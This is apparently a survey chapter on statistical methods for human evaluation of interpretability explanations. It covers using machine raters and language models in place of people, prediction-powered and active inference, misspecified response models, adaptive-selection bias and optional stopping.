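Several studies of explanations instead aim to help people as much as possible while the study is running. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, built a system that chooses among 20 combinations of explanations for players of Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players try to answer before a question ends. After each question, the system uses the player's result to update its predictions of which combination will help most. In a study of 20 crowdworkers and 20 expert players, players did better with selected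 explanations than with all of them or none. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (2023) describes a related method that learns which explanations to show a person first. *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (2021) combines the approach with a Gaussian process, but reports only preliminary experiments on data sets.

These systems soon stop showing combinations that seem unhelpful, which benefits their users. But a combination that does badly in its first few trials may never get enough judgements to show whether it is really worse. In Quizbowl, the best combination may vary between players and questions, so the system doesn't have to identify a single best one. A researcher who needs to choose one combination for future use should test the leading candidates against each other on the same inputs.

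## Using machine predictions of human answers

SigLIP's predictions helped decide which photographs people saw, but a machine rater has other uses. It can screen explanations before a study, so that people test only the promising ones, or it can replace people entirely. It can also predict answers for the whole pool while people judge a small sample, and the researcher can use their judgments to correct the machine's errors.

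### Screening explanations before a study

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed *simulated evaluations*, which replace the participant with a machine learning algorithm. The researcher generates many examples of what a participant would see, each with its right answer. For forward simulation, an example is an input with its explanation, and the right answer is the explained model's output. The researcher trains the algorithm on some of the examples and measures its accuracy on new ones. Repeating this for each candidate explanation shows which ones contain the information the task requires.

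Chen and colleagues compared the algorithm with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they took the human results from *Evaluating Explainable AI*. For the other two, they recruited 80 people per task on Mechanical Turk, 20 per condition. Each person practised on 15 examples with feedback, then answered 15 without it. In one task, participants judged whether the model's output would rise if a given feature increased. In the other, they judged whether the model's training data contained a particular error, in which an average had replaced some people's ages.

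Besides LIME, the explanations were Anchors (rules that almost guarantee the model's output), SHAP (scores that divide a prediction among the features) and GAMs (models that add up a separate curve for each feature). The algorithm's results for the first two tasks come from training it on 16 examples, close to the number people had.

| Task | Explanation | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
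|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

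In the second and third tasks, the explanations that clearly helped the algorithm also helped people, and the differences in the human results were statistically significant. The first task is weaker evidence because the human results have margins of error of 7 to 9 points, and their error ranges overlap.

Chen and colleagues stress that the algorithm's accuracy doesn't predict people's accuracy. With 100 training examples, the algorithm predicted the output perfectly from LIME, probably because LIME's weights roughly add up to the output. People don't add up weights reliably. In the second task, many participants learned to use LIME but others didn't. The method is therefore better for ruling out explanations than for approving them. If a well-trained algorithm can't find the answer in an explanation, people probably can't either, unless they have relevant knowledge that the algorithm lacks.

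Simulated evaluations can also help decide how many inputs to show. In the third task, the algorithm's accuracy with SHAP fell from 100% with 1,000 data points per question to 84% with ten and 63% with one. Chen and colleagues therefore showed people 1,000 points at once, as scatter plots.

Using a ready-made model in place of the trained algorithm can give misleading results. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared three explanation methods by masking parts of images and measuring how accurately people and an existing classifier labelled what was left. In some conditions, the method that was worst for people gave the classifier its highest accuracy.

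### Replacing people with a similarity score

The human ratings of units in vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* cost at least \$12,000 and covered 767 units. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. The study tried to predict people's accuracy from how sparse a unit's activations were and how sharply they peaked within an image, but found no meaningful relation.

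Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had more success with a program that answers the question itself by comparing images. Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of example images $E$, measured by DreamSim, a model adjusted to match human judgements of similarity. Let $q^+$ and $E^+$ be the strongly activating images and $q^-$ and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. The predicted probability of a correct choice is

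$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) - s(q^-, E^+) + s(q^-, E^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. Zimmermann and colleagues set $\alpha$ using 5% of the rated units. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 questions.

These scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's accuracy across models and 0.80 across units. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 across units, because only about 30 people had rated each unit and their average was noisy. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the program's predictions on units nobody had rated. For each of two models, they selected the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest, then tested them with 236 people. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with randomly chosen units in between. The researchers then scored more than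 70 million units from 835 models.

A machine rater that matches people also reproduces the faults of their task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the human task but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Guessing would score 50%, but 62 people scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50, and 46 others scored 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, another image classifier. Participants could rule out the wrong image because it resembled the weakly activating examples. The similarity score can benefit from the same shortcut, since its formula includes those examples.

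With the original examples, people had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and find a larger gain for ViT-B/32 (about 27 points) than for ResNet-50 (about 23). But ResNet-50 had less room for improvement above its baseline. Both gains are about 57% of the possible improvement, so the data don't clearly favour either model. In their own study, Colin and colleagues instead asked people to click where a feature responds in a new image or to describe the feature in words, so there was no wrong image to rule out.

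### Language models as raters

For features of language models, researchers usually replace people with another language model and compare its answers with people's on a small sample. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with their three annotators on 30 features, and 97.3% of the annotators' predictions of whether a text would activate a feature matched the model's. Liu and colleagues found that their system's pass-or-fail decisions matched one rater's on 38 of 40 explanations and the other's on 37. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a language model judged whether artificially changing a feature's activation had a particular effect on the text another model wrote. It agreed with the main annotator 92% of the time, and a second annotator did so 93% of the time.

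The details of these checks make the figures less reassuring. The annotators in *Many Are My Names* saw the language model's note about the effect, which may have made them more likely to agree. Jin and colleagues' annotators wrote their own explanation of each feature before predicting, so their answers don't show whether people given the machine-written explanations that GPT-5-mini used would make the same predictions as it did.

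Even 97.3% agreement can be too low for comparing methods. Jin and colleagues' new autoencoder scored 92.4% on these predictions and the standard version scored 92.1%. This 0.3-point difference is much smaller than the 2.7% of predictions on which people and GPT-5-mini differed, and they don't claim an improvement on this measure. The scores from people and GPT-5-mini also had an average correlation of only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for the three annotators.

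High agreement is especially misleading when one answer is rare, because a rater can agree with people most of the time by always giving the common answer. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) asked a language model and three psychologists which of 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists judged 138 valid and the model 286, with 103 in common. The model and the psychologists agreed on 70% of the features, but a rater that rejected every feature would have agreed with the psychologists on 81%. Replacing the psychologists with the model would have raised the estimated share of valid features from 19% to 40%. The study kept a psychologist to check the model's labels.

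A check should therefore report the error rate for each answer separately. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks the ranking of methods instead. Four people and two language models scored pictures that three methods had generated for 100 features, and the same method scored highest with the people and with both models. This is encouraging, but a random guess would also pick the people's top method one time in three.

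*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) sampled equal numbers of features from five categories assigned by GPT-4, so that people would check enough features in the rare categories. Two annotators disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of the features. Agreement was lowest for the category that included uninterpretable features, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the others. Because the sample was balanced, estimating the disagreement rate for all features would require weighting each category's rate by its size.

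### Scores that change with the pipeline

Machine raters are popular because they are cheap. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features would cost about \$1,300 with an open model, compared with about \$200,000 for earlier methods. Part of the saving came from simpler questions. In the older method, *simulation*, the language model uses an explanation to predict the feature's activation on every word. In *detection*, it only identifies which texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI found that larger and smaller models scored the same explanations differently, and that fuzzing failed badly on texts with the wrong words marked. Only 20 of the 70 texts in each test were of this kind, so a rater that approved everything would be right 71% of the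 time.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such scores depend on choices unrelated to the autoencoder's quality. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the language model that wrote the explanations and their wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, across four scoring methods and two models. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

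Average scores were fairly stable, but scores for individual features varied between random draws. With simulation or detection, the ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who uses such a score to pick features for a human study may therefore be picking almost at random. The experiment had no human raters, so it did not test whether the scores match people's judgements.

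Collecting more machine judgements reduces some of this noise but can't show that people would agree. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (*From Activation to Intervention*, 2026) had GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two images activates a feature more strongly, using 5,000 pairs for each combination of data set and image model. They tested whether adding pictures of what changes when the feature is weakened or strengthened improved its accuracy. On one set of bird photographs, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.8%. With so many pairs, this result is fairly precise for GPT-5.6-Terra, but the pictures might help people more or not at all.

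### Correcting the machine with human answers

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses machine predictions without assuming that they are right. A machine predicts the human answer for every input in the pool, people answer for a random subset, and the average difference between the human and predicted answers on that subset corrects the machine's average.

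Let $f(x)$ be the machine's answer for input $x$ in a pool of $N$ inputs, and let $h_i$ be a person's answer for the $i$th of $n$ randomly drawn inputs. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x f(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(h_i - f(x_i)\big).$$

Over repeated draws, the second term averages the human mean minus the machine mean. Adding the machine mean leaves the human mean, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the machine is. The first term has no sampling error, because the machine has answered for the whole pool. If the pool is much larger than $n$ and the human answers are independent, the variance is therefore

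$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h - f)}{n}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{n}$$

for human answers alone.

Suppose the human answers have a variance of 0.25, as in the earlier study with 120 judgements and a standard error of 0.046. If the differences have a variance of 0.0625, then 30 human judgements, a quarter as many, give the same standard error, because $0.0625/30 = 0.25/120$.

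That saving isn't possible in every study with the same total variance. In the earlier example, 0.16 of the 0.25 came from noise in individual answers, which a machine that sees only the input can't predict. Even if it predicted the average answer to every input perfectly, the differences between its predictions and people's answers would have a variance of 0.16, and the study would still need 77 judgements. The saving is largest when people agree about each input but their answers differ between inputs, as with clear concepts in photographs. In forward simulation, noise may make up most of the variance.

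Small subsets also make the standard error hard to estimate. If the machine gives yes/no answers and errs equally often in each direction, a variance of 0.0625 means that it disagrees with people on one input in 16. About 14% of subsets of 30 inputs will then contain no disagreements, and for those the usual calculation gives a standard error of zero. The human answers used for the correction also need to be separate from any used to train the machine, because otherwise the differences between human and machine answers will look too small.

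### When agreement doesn't save judgements

If the machine's errors vary more than people's answers do, the correction adds more noise than the machine removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic dealt with this in a later version called PPI++, which multiplies the machine's answers by a number $\lambda$ wherever they appear in the estimate. In a large pool, the best value is $\lambda = \operatorname{Cov}(h, f)/\operatorname{Var}(f)$, which gives a variance of

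$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)\,(1 - \rho^2)}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and machine answers. If they are uncorrelated, $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate is the plain average of the human answers. The researcher has to estimate $\lambda$, so with few human answers the result can still be slightly worse than that average.

The table shows the results of both formulas for two of the studies above and for the machine rater from the earlier lizard example. The last two columns give the number of human judgements needed to estimate how common the "yes" answer is, as a percentage of the number needed without the machine.

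| Question | Agreement | Basic correction | With the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the feature have this effect? (*Many Are My Names*) | 92% | 33% | 31% |
| Is the feature valid? (*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*) | 70% | 168% | 88% |
| Does the photograph show a lizard? | 98.8% | 120% | 60% |

The lizard rater has the highest agreement, but a study that uses it with the basic correction needs more judgements than one without the correction. The rater makes few errors, but lizards are also rare, and most of the errors are false alarms. For the valid features, the language model saves only 12% even with the best $\lambda$. A pilot in which people and the machine judge the same random inputs would show the likely saving before the main study.

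The machine's answers can come from something other than a language model. In a study of decision trees, $f$ could be the response time predicted from a proxy such as path length, using a model fitted to earlier participants' times. When the aim is to compare two explanation methods, however, the machine has to predict the difference between people's answers with each method. A machine that only predicts which inputs are hard may not reduce the number of human answers needed, because a paired comparison already cancels out difficulty that both methods share.

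### Sending people the inputs the machine may get wrong

Prediction-powered inference chooses the inputs for people at random. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès choose more of those on which the machine is likely to be wrong. The program gives each input $x_i$ a probability $\pi_i$ of going to a person. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left[f(x_i) + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\big(h_i - f(x_i)\big)\right].$$

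Dividing by $\pi_i$ corrects for the imbalance, as the weights do in importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased as long as every input has some chance of going to a person, because $\xi_i/\pi_i$ is 1 on average. SigLIP-guided sampling uses predictions only to choose inputs, whereas this method also uses them as provisional answers for the inputs that nobody judges.

For a fixed expected number of judgements, the variance is smallest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the human and machine answers. If the machine gives a well-calibrated probability $p$ of a "yes", $\pi_i$ should be proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. An input with $p = 0.5$ should go to a person about five times as often as one with $p = 0.99$. Selection by expected information gain avoids ambiguous inputs, but here they get many judgements because their answers contribute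 most to the error of the average.

Suppose the average squared difference is still 0.0625, but the machine disagrees with people on 25% of the inputs in one fifth of the pool and on about 1.6% of the rest. The best sampling probabilities are four times as high in the difficult fifth, so half of the judgements go there. The variance falls from $0.0625/n$ to $0.04/n$, so about 19 judgements give the same variance as 30 random ones. In the lizard example, with the machine's flags converted to calibrated probabilities, the method needs about 17% of the judgements that a study without the machine would need, compared with 60% for a random subset. Optimal allocation gave the same saving and has the same weakness when the machine misses lizards.

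If the machine is equally unreliable on every input, choosing inputs this way has no advantage over a random subset. If it is confident where it is wrong, choosing this way is worse than choosing at random. In the example, reversing the probabilities so that easy inputs go to people four times as often as difficult ones raises the number of judgements needed to about 87. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their probabilities with uniform random selection. They also describe a version in which the machine learns from human answers as they arrive. The estimate remains unbiased because each prediction and selection probability is fixed before the answer to that input is known.

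The method was tested on data from opinion polls, a census and protein research. Its guarantee of an unbiased average would carry over to interpretability studies, but the reduction in human judgements would depend on how well a machine predicts people's answers about explanations and how reliably it flags the predictions likely to be wrong. Even a large reduction may save little money if most of the budget goes on recruiting participants and teaching them the task.

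## Errors from wrong assumptions about people and from adaptive selection

Most of the calculations so far assumed that participants are interchangeable, that their answers are stable and that the response model is correct. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a program that selects its own data relies on its model twice, to choose the question and to interpret the answer. A wrong assumption can therefore spoil both the data and the analysis.

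### Differences between people

Suppose ten people each judge a small apartment with three bathrooms, and six say "yes". Under a response model in which all ten share one belief, each "yes" multiplies the odds of the bathroom belief by nine and each "no" divides them by nine. The two extra "yes" answers give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988, even though four people said "no". More likely, people hold different beliefs. If a share $s$ of people count bathrooms, the expected rate of "yes" answers is $0.1 + 0.8s$, so a rate of 60% suggests that about 62% of people count bathrooms.

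A *hierarchical* response model allows for this. It gives each person their own unknown, such as a skill or a belief, and treats these unknowns as draws from a population whose average and spread the researcher also estimates. Suppose earlier participants predicted a model correctly 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. A new participant then gets nine of ten predictions right. If a beta distribution describes the population, what the researcher knows about other people counts as much as 20 answers from the new participant, 14 of them right. The estimate of this person's accuracy is

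$$\frac{14 + 9}{20 + 10} \approx 77\%.$$

If the participant went on to get 36 of 40 right, the estimate would rise to 83%.

Such a model is essential for comparing people who take adaptive tests, because each person sees different questions. In the trivia model of Gautheron and colleagues, if a program matched each question's difficulty to the person's ability, everyone's raw score would be near 50%. Two people with abilities of 1 and −1 would then have similar raw scores, although the first would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time and the second 27%.

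Tyagi, Dukkipati and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves*, separated the benefit of a hierarchical model from that of adaptive selection. They simulated studies of how strongly a brain must be stimulated before a muscle responds, with 16 stimuli per person before a treatment and 16 after it. With evenly spread stimuli, detecting a change with 80% probability took 16 participants using an ordinary test and 14 using a hierarchical analysis. With stimuli chosen by expected information gain, it took 11 using the ordinary test and 10 using the hierarchical analysis. Most of the saving therefore came from choosing the stimuli. However, the program chose them using the same kind of model that generated the simulated people, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when people differ from that model.

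### Many people or long sessions

Recruiting and training a participant costs money before the first useful judgement. If that cost equals $F$ judgements, and every judgement concerns a different input, the number of judgements per person that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

$$\sqrt{F \times \frac{v_{\text{rest}}}{v_{\text{person}}}},$$

where $v_{\text{person}}$ is the variance between people's averages and $v_{\text{rest}}$ is all the other variance in a judgement. In the earlier example these were 0.01 and 0.24. If a participant costs as much as six judgements to recruit and train, the best session has 12 judgements. The table compares three ways to spend the equivalent of 1,800 judgements.

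| People | Judgements each | Judgements in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84 | 1,680 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 1.7 points |
| 225 | 2 | 450 | 2.4 points |

Long sessions also tire people and make online participants more likely to leave before the end, which Gautheron and colleagues mention but the calculation leaves out. However, the formula applies only to an average over people. A researcher who wants to know what each participant believes needs enough answers from each one.

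Large differences between people can also hide the effect under study, as in the Mechanical Turk pilot by Lage and colleagues. Comparing each person's own answers under different conditions removes these differences, but each person then answers more questions and has more time to change.

### Learning and fatigue

Suppose people's accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 80% over a session as they get used to the task. If the program shows short explanations in the first half and long ones in the second, people will average 65% on the short ones and 75% on the long ones, even if both are equally clear. Adaptive programs easily produce such patterns because they stay on one topic until the expected gain has fallen, then move on, so topic is correlated with position in the session.

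With a fixed batch, the researcher can give each participant the inputs in a different random order. Each input is equally likely to come early or late, so participants' learning during the study doesn't favour one kind of input. An adaptive program can't shuffle the whole sequence, because its choice of the next input depends on the last answer. It can choose inputs in blocks of perhaps five and shuffle each block, which removes order effects within blocks but not between them.

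*Control questions* measure the change directly. The researcher places questions of the same kind at the start and end of every session. These should use different inputs of equal difficulty, and their order should be randomised in case one is harder. With one control at each end and 100 participants, a rise from 60% to 80% has a standard error of about 6 points and is easy to see. With ten participants, the standard error is about 20 points, so the controls are nearly useless.

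The response model can also include the change. In the framework of Kerrigan and colleagues, the probability of an answer may depend on all earlier questions and answers. A simple version adds a trend to the trivia model:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i + \gamma t - \delta_d)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of questions already answered. A positive $\gamma$ stands for learning and a negative one for fatigue. This works only if some questions appear at different points in different sessions. If the hard questions always come last, the data can't distinguish a hard question from a tired participant.

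Other models assume that ability changes randomly over time. Suppose a participant's numerical answers have a noise variance of 1, and the quantity they measure changes by a random amount with a variance of 0.01 between questions. The variance of the researcher's estimate then settles at about 0.095, no matter how many questions the participant answers. If the quantity didn't change, ten or eleven answers would give an equally precise estimate, so there is little point in asking many more in this example.

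### A belief that the researcher left out

A response model is *misspecified* if no setting of its unknowns reproduces how people answer. Suppose the researcher lists the same two beliefs as before, that only floor area counts or that bathrooms count too, but the participant thinks the price depends on distance to the subway. Half of the small three-bathroom apartments in the pool are near a station, so the participant says "yes" to half of them.

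The program starts with one of these apartments, which has the highest expected gain. Each "no" cancels a "yes" and returns the two beliefs to even odds, so the program asks the same kind of question again. Under the earlier stopping rule, with a minimum gain of 0.05 bits, the session ends when one answer leads by two, which takes four questions on average. The program then gives a probability of 0.988 to one of the two beliefs, though both are wrong.

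Asking about a medium apartment priced close to a million dollars and next to a station would have revealed the participant's belief. But under both listed beliefs, the participant has an even chance of saying "yes" to that apartment, so the question's expected gain is zero and the program never selects it.

The researcher can detect the problem by checking the model's predictions against the answers as they arrive. Gautheron and colleagues recommend recording, before the participant responds, the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. In this example, the model predicts that the first two answers will match in 82% of sessions, or about 33 out of 40. Participants who think only of the subway would give matching answers in about 20 out of 40. A single session is very weak evidence, because half of the participants who think only of the subway also give two matching answers.

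Choosing some inputs at random makes it possible to ask the missing question. If the pool holds equal numbers of small, medium and large apartments, choosing one question in five at random lowers the expected gain of the first question from 0.531 to 0.466 bits. Only about one question in 30 would concern a medium apartment near a station, so researchers would need many participants to see the pattern.

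A better approach is to include rival explanations in the response model from the start. If the subway belief has the same prior probability as the other two, the expected gain of the medium apartment next to a station rises from zero to 0.125 bits. Two matching answers also no longer end the session, because both kinds of question still have expected gains above 0.05 bits. But the researcher has to think of the rival belief first, and a few open-ended interviews before the study may be the easiest way to find it.

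### A straight line through a curve

A model can also assume the wrong shape for the relationship between two variables. Tang and colleagues simulated data from the curve $y = 1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$ plus noise and had the program fit a straight line. In an interpretability study, $x$ could be the length of an explanation and $y$ a measure of understanding that first rises with length and then falls.

If the line were right, the most informative inputs to ask about between $x = 0$ and $x = 4$ would be the two ends, since they determine its slope best. But the curve equals 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is flat at 1, while the curve reaches 3 in the middle and averages 2.33. More judgements at the ends only reduce the program's estimated uncertainty without correcting the line. The fitted line's mean squared error over the range is 2.13, compared with 0.36 for the best possible straight line.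 Inputs spread evenly over the range would approximately produce that best line.

Tang and colleagues multiply the expected information gain by a factor that shrinks when the chosen inputs differ too much from the test inputs. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which MMD-critic minimizes when it picks prototypes. On the curved data, choosing inputs this way gave better predictions than choosing them at random or by expected information gain alone.

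A third rule also favours inputs where errors from limited data are likely to offset the errors built into the model. It did best in all three of Tang and colleagues' simulated tasks. In two of the tasks it chose the least representative inputs of any method, so representativeness can't fully explain its performance. Both rules have settings that the researcher must choose, and Tang and colleagues leave automating this choice to future work.

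### Preparing for the worst case

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the choice of questions as a game against an opponent who may distort the response model by a limited amount. The best question is the one that remains most informative under the worst distortion. The solution depends on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which expresses how far the researcher trusts the model, and it changes the way beliefs are updated:

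$$p_\alpha(\theta \mid y, x) \propto p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, x)^\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with a smaller $\alpha$ each answer counts for less. In the apartment example with $\alpha = 0.5$, one "yes" raises the probability of the bathroom belief from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0.9, and two raise it to 0.9 instead of 0.988. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces overconfidence but doesn't help the program find the subway belief, because the apartment that would reveal it still has a gain of zero.

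The robust method's advantage varied in simulations. In a regression whose noise had more extreme values than the model assumed, the error was 0.68 with random inputs, 0.26 with inputs chosen by ordinary information gain, and 0.25 with the best robust setting. In a test that divided 100 people between two versions of something, where answers varied more than the model assumed, the robust method lowered the average error from 0.106 to 0.071.

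The setting with the lowest error achieved that improvement by assigning all 100 people to one version and relying on the prior for the other. This worked because the simulation drew the true values from that prior, but no researcher comparing two explanations could accept such a design. With $\alpha = 0.278$, the method assigned 18 people to one version and 82 to the other, and the error was 0.075. With $\alpha = 0.011$, the error was 0.120, worse than with no protection. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe the choice of $\alpha$ as subjective, so a researcher would have to justify it as they would a prior.

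### Averages over chosen inputs

Even a program with a perfect response model selects an unrepresentative set of inputs. Suppose people correctly predict a model's behaviour on 90% of the easy inputs, which make up four fifths of the pool, and on 50% of the hard ones. Their average accuracy over the pool is 82%. If the program takes 80% of its judgements from the hard inputs, the unweighted average accuracy is 58%. Collecting more judgements in the same proportions makes the researcher more certain of 58%, which is the wrong figure for the pool.

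The fixed weights used in importance sampling would correct this if the selection probabilities stayed the same. In an adaptive study, those probabilities change after every answer, and an input usually leaves the pool once someone has judged it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case.

Let the pool have $N$ inputs, let $h_m$ be the answer to the $m$th one chosen, and let $q_m$ be the probability with which the program chose it from those remaining. At each step, the earlier answers are already known, and $h_m/q_m$ is an unbiased estimate of the total over the remaining inputs. Every step therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's average:

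$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{t<m} h_t + \frac{h_m}{q_m}\right).$$

A plain average of these estimates is unbiased but gives too much influence to inputs judged early. Farquhar and colleagues combine them in proportions that remove this imbalance. For a study of $M$ judgements, the result is $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m v_m h_m$ with

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

If the program chooses inputs at random, every weight is 1. The weights also become more even as the study covers more of the pool, and if people judge every input, every weight is again 1.

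For example, a pool might contain three inputs, one hard and two easy. People always fail on the hard one and always succeed on the easy ones, so the true average success rate is 2/3. The program picks the hard input first with probability 0.6 and each easy one with probability 0.2, then picks one of the remaining two at random.

| Inputs judged | Probability | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
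| Hard, then easy | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Easy, then hard | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Easy, then easy | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Average over repeated studies | | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The weighted averages from repeated studies average out to the correct score, but a single study can produce an impossible score of 117%. The weights also don't remove the effects of learning and fatigue, because they are calculated as if an answer doesn't depend on when the question is asked.

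Weights can correct the average only if every remaining input has some chance of selection, as in importance sampling. A program that always takes the highest-scoring input doesn't meet this condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random with a small probability, or giving inputs with higher scores a higher probability of selection.

Taking the top-scoring input most of the time and a random one otherwise can waste most of the judgements. Suppose a program chooses 100 inputs from 1,000 and takes the top-scoring input four times in five. The random inputs have an average weight of about 4.8 and the top-scoring ones about 0.05. About 96% of the total weight falls on some 20 random inputs, and the other 80 judgements hardly affect the estimate. Selection probabilities that rise gradually with the score avoid most of this waste.

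Farquhar and colleagues also discuss an older argument that unweighted data needs no correction because a Bayesian analysis takes account of which inputs people saw. They reply that this assumes the response model is correct. In the example with easy and hard inputs, a model with a separate accuracy for each group would recover 82%, but a model with a single accuracy for both would give 58%.

The weights may do harm when the judgements are used to train a machine rater. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, they improved linear regression but had little effect on neural networks or made them slightly worse. Networks tend to fit their training examples too closely, which makes their errors on those examples look too small. Selecting unusually hard examples partly offset that bias.

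### Active testing

*Active testing* estimates a model's average error with as few labels as possible by choosing which inputs to label. In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input. They choose inputs with probability proportional to the predicted error and correct the average with the weights above. If they have enough computing power, they also update the surrogate as labels arrive.

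The method needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on two simpler sets of images, and about half as many on a set with 100 categories. The surrogate had to be different from the model under test. When a network was trained on only 250 images, choosing test images by its own uncertainty gave a worse estimate than random selection, because the network was confident about some of its mistakes. A random forest, which needs much less compute, worked best as the surrogate in that test because it made different mistakes from the network.

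In a human study, the error on an input could be a participant's failure to predict the model. Noise in participants' answers then weakens the method. If each answer is either right or wrong, choosing inputs in proportion to their probability of a wrong answer gives the same variance as random selection from a large pool, even if the program knows those probabilities exactly. In the example with 10% and 50% errors, both variances are $0.148/n$. Choosing inputs in proportion to the square root of the error probability gives $0.123/n$, which is about 17% lower.

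Kossen and colleagues did find savings for right-or-wrong errors on one set of images. They set a minimum selection probability, which may explain part of the difference. They also reported median squared errors, which give little weight to rare but large mistakes. A researcher planning a forward simulation study should expect much less than a fourfold saving unless a pilot shows that people's errors are highly predictable.

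### Using the judgements again

Inputs chosen for one purpose can work poorly for another. Kossen and colleagues found that choosing inputs by mutual information, which is good for training a model, did worse for testing than choosing by plain uncertainty. Mutual information avoids noisy inputs, but those inputs still count towards the average. Farquhar and colleagues cite a related warning that data sets often stay in use longer than the algorithms that selected them.

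If the researcher has stored the selection probabilities, weights can make old judgements usable for a new question, at a price. In the example with 80 judgements on hard inputs and 20 on easy ones, the hard ones get a weight of 0.25 and the easy ones 4. For a new quantity that has nothing to do with difficulty, the 100 weighted judgements are worth

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{325} \approx 31$$

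random ones. If the study left out part of the pool altogether, the old judgements contain no information about that part.

A *random reserve* is a share of the judgements that the researcher collects on randomly drawn inputs, regardless of what the program recommends. If the researcher reserves 30 of 120 judgements, 90 remain for adaptive selection, and the standard error of the adaptive result rises by about 15%. But the reserved judgements give an unbiased estimate of any average they can measure, including averages nobody had thought of when the study began.

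The reserve also checks the adaptive result. If the true accuracy is 82%, the average of 30 random judgements has a standard error of about 7 points, so it would usually expose the mistaken figure of 58% but not an error of 5 points. Researchers have to spread the random questions through the session, because a reserve collected at the end would measure practised or tired participants. A reserve of yes/no ratings would not help a later researcher who needs forward simulation.

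### Stopping when the result looks good

Choosing inputs adaptively and choosing when to stop are separate sources of error. In simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, the program chose stimuli adaptively for a fixed number of stimuli and participants, and false positives stayed within the intended 5%. False positives increase when a researcher checks the result repeatedly and stops once it is significant.

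Suppose two explanations are equally good. A researcher who tests the difference once at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing five times at equal intervals, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance to about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%, and with no limit on the number of judgements, a false positive is eventually certain.

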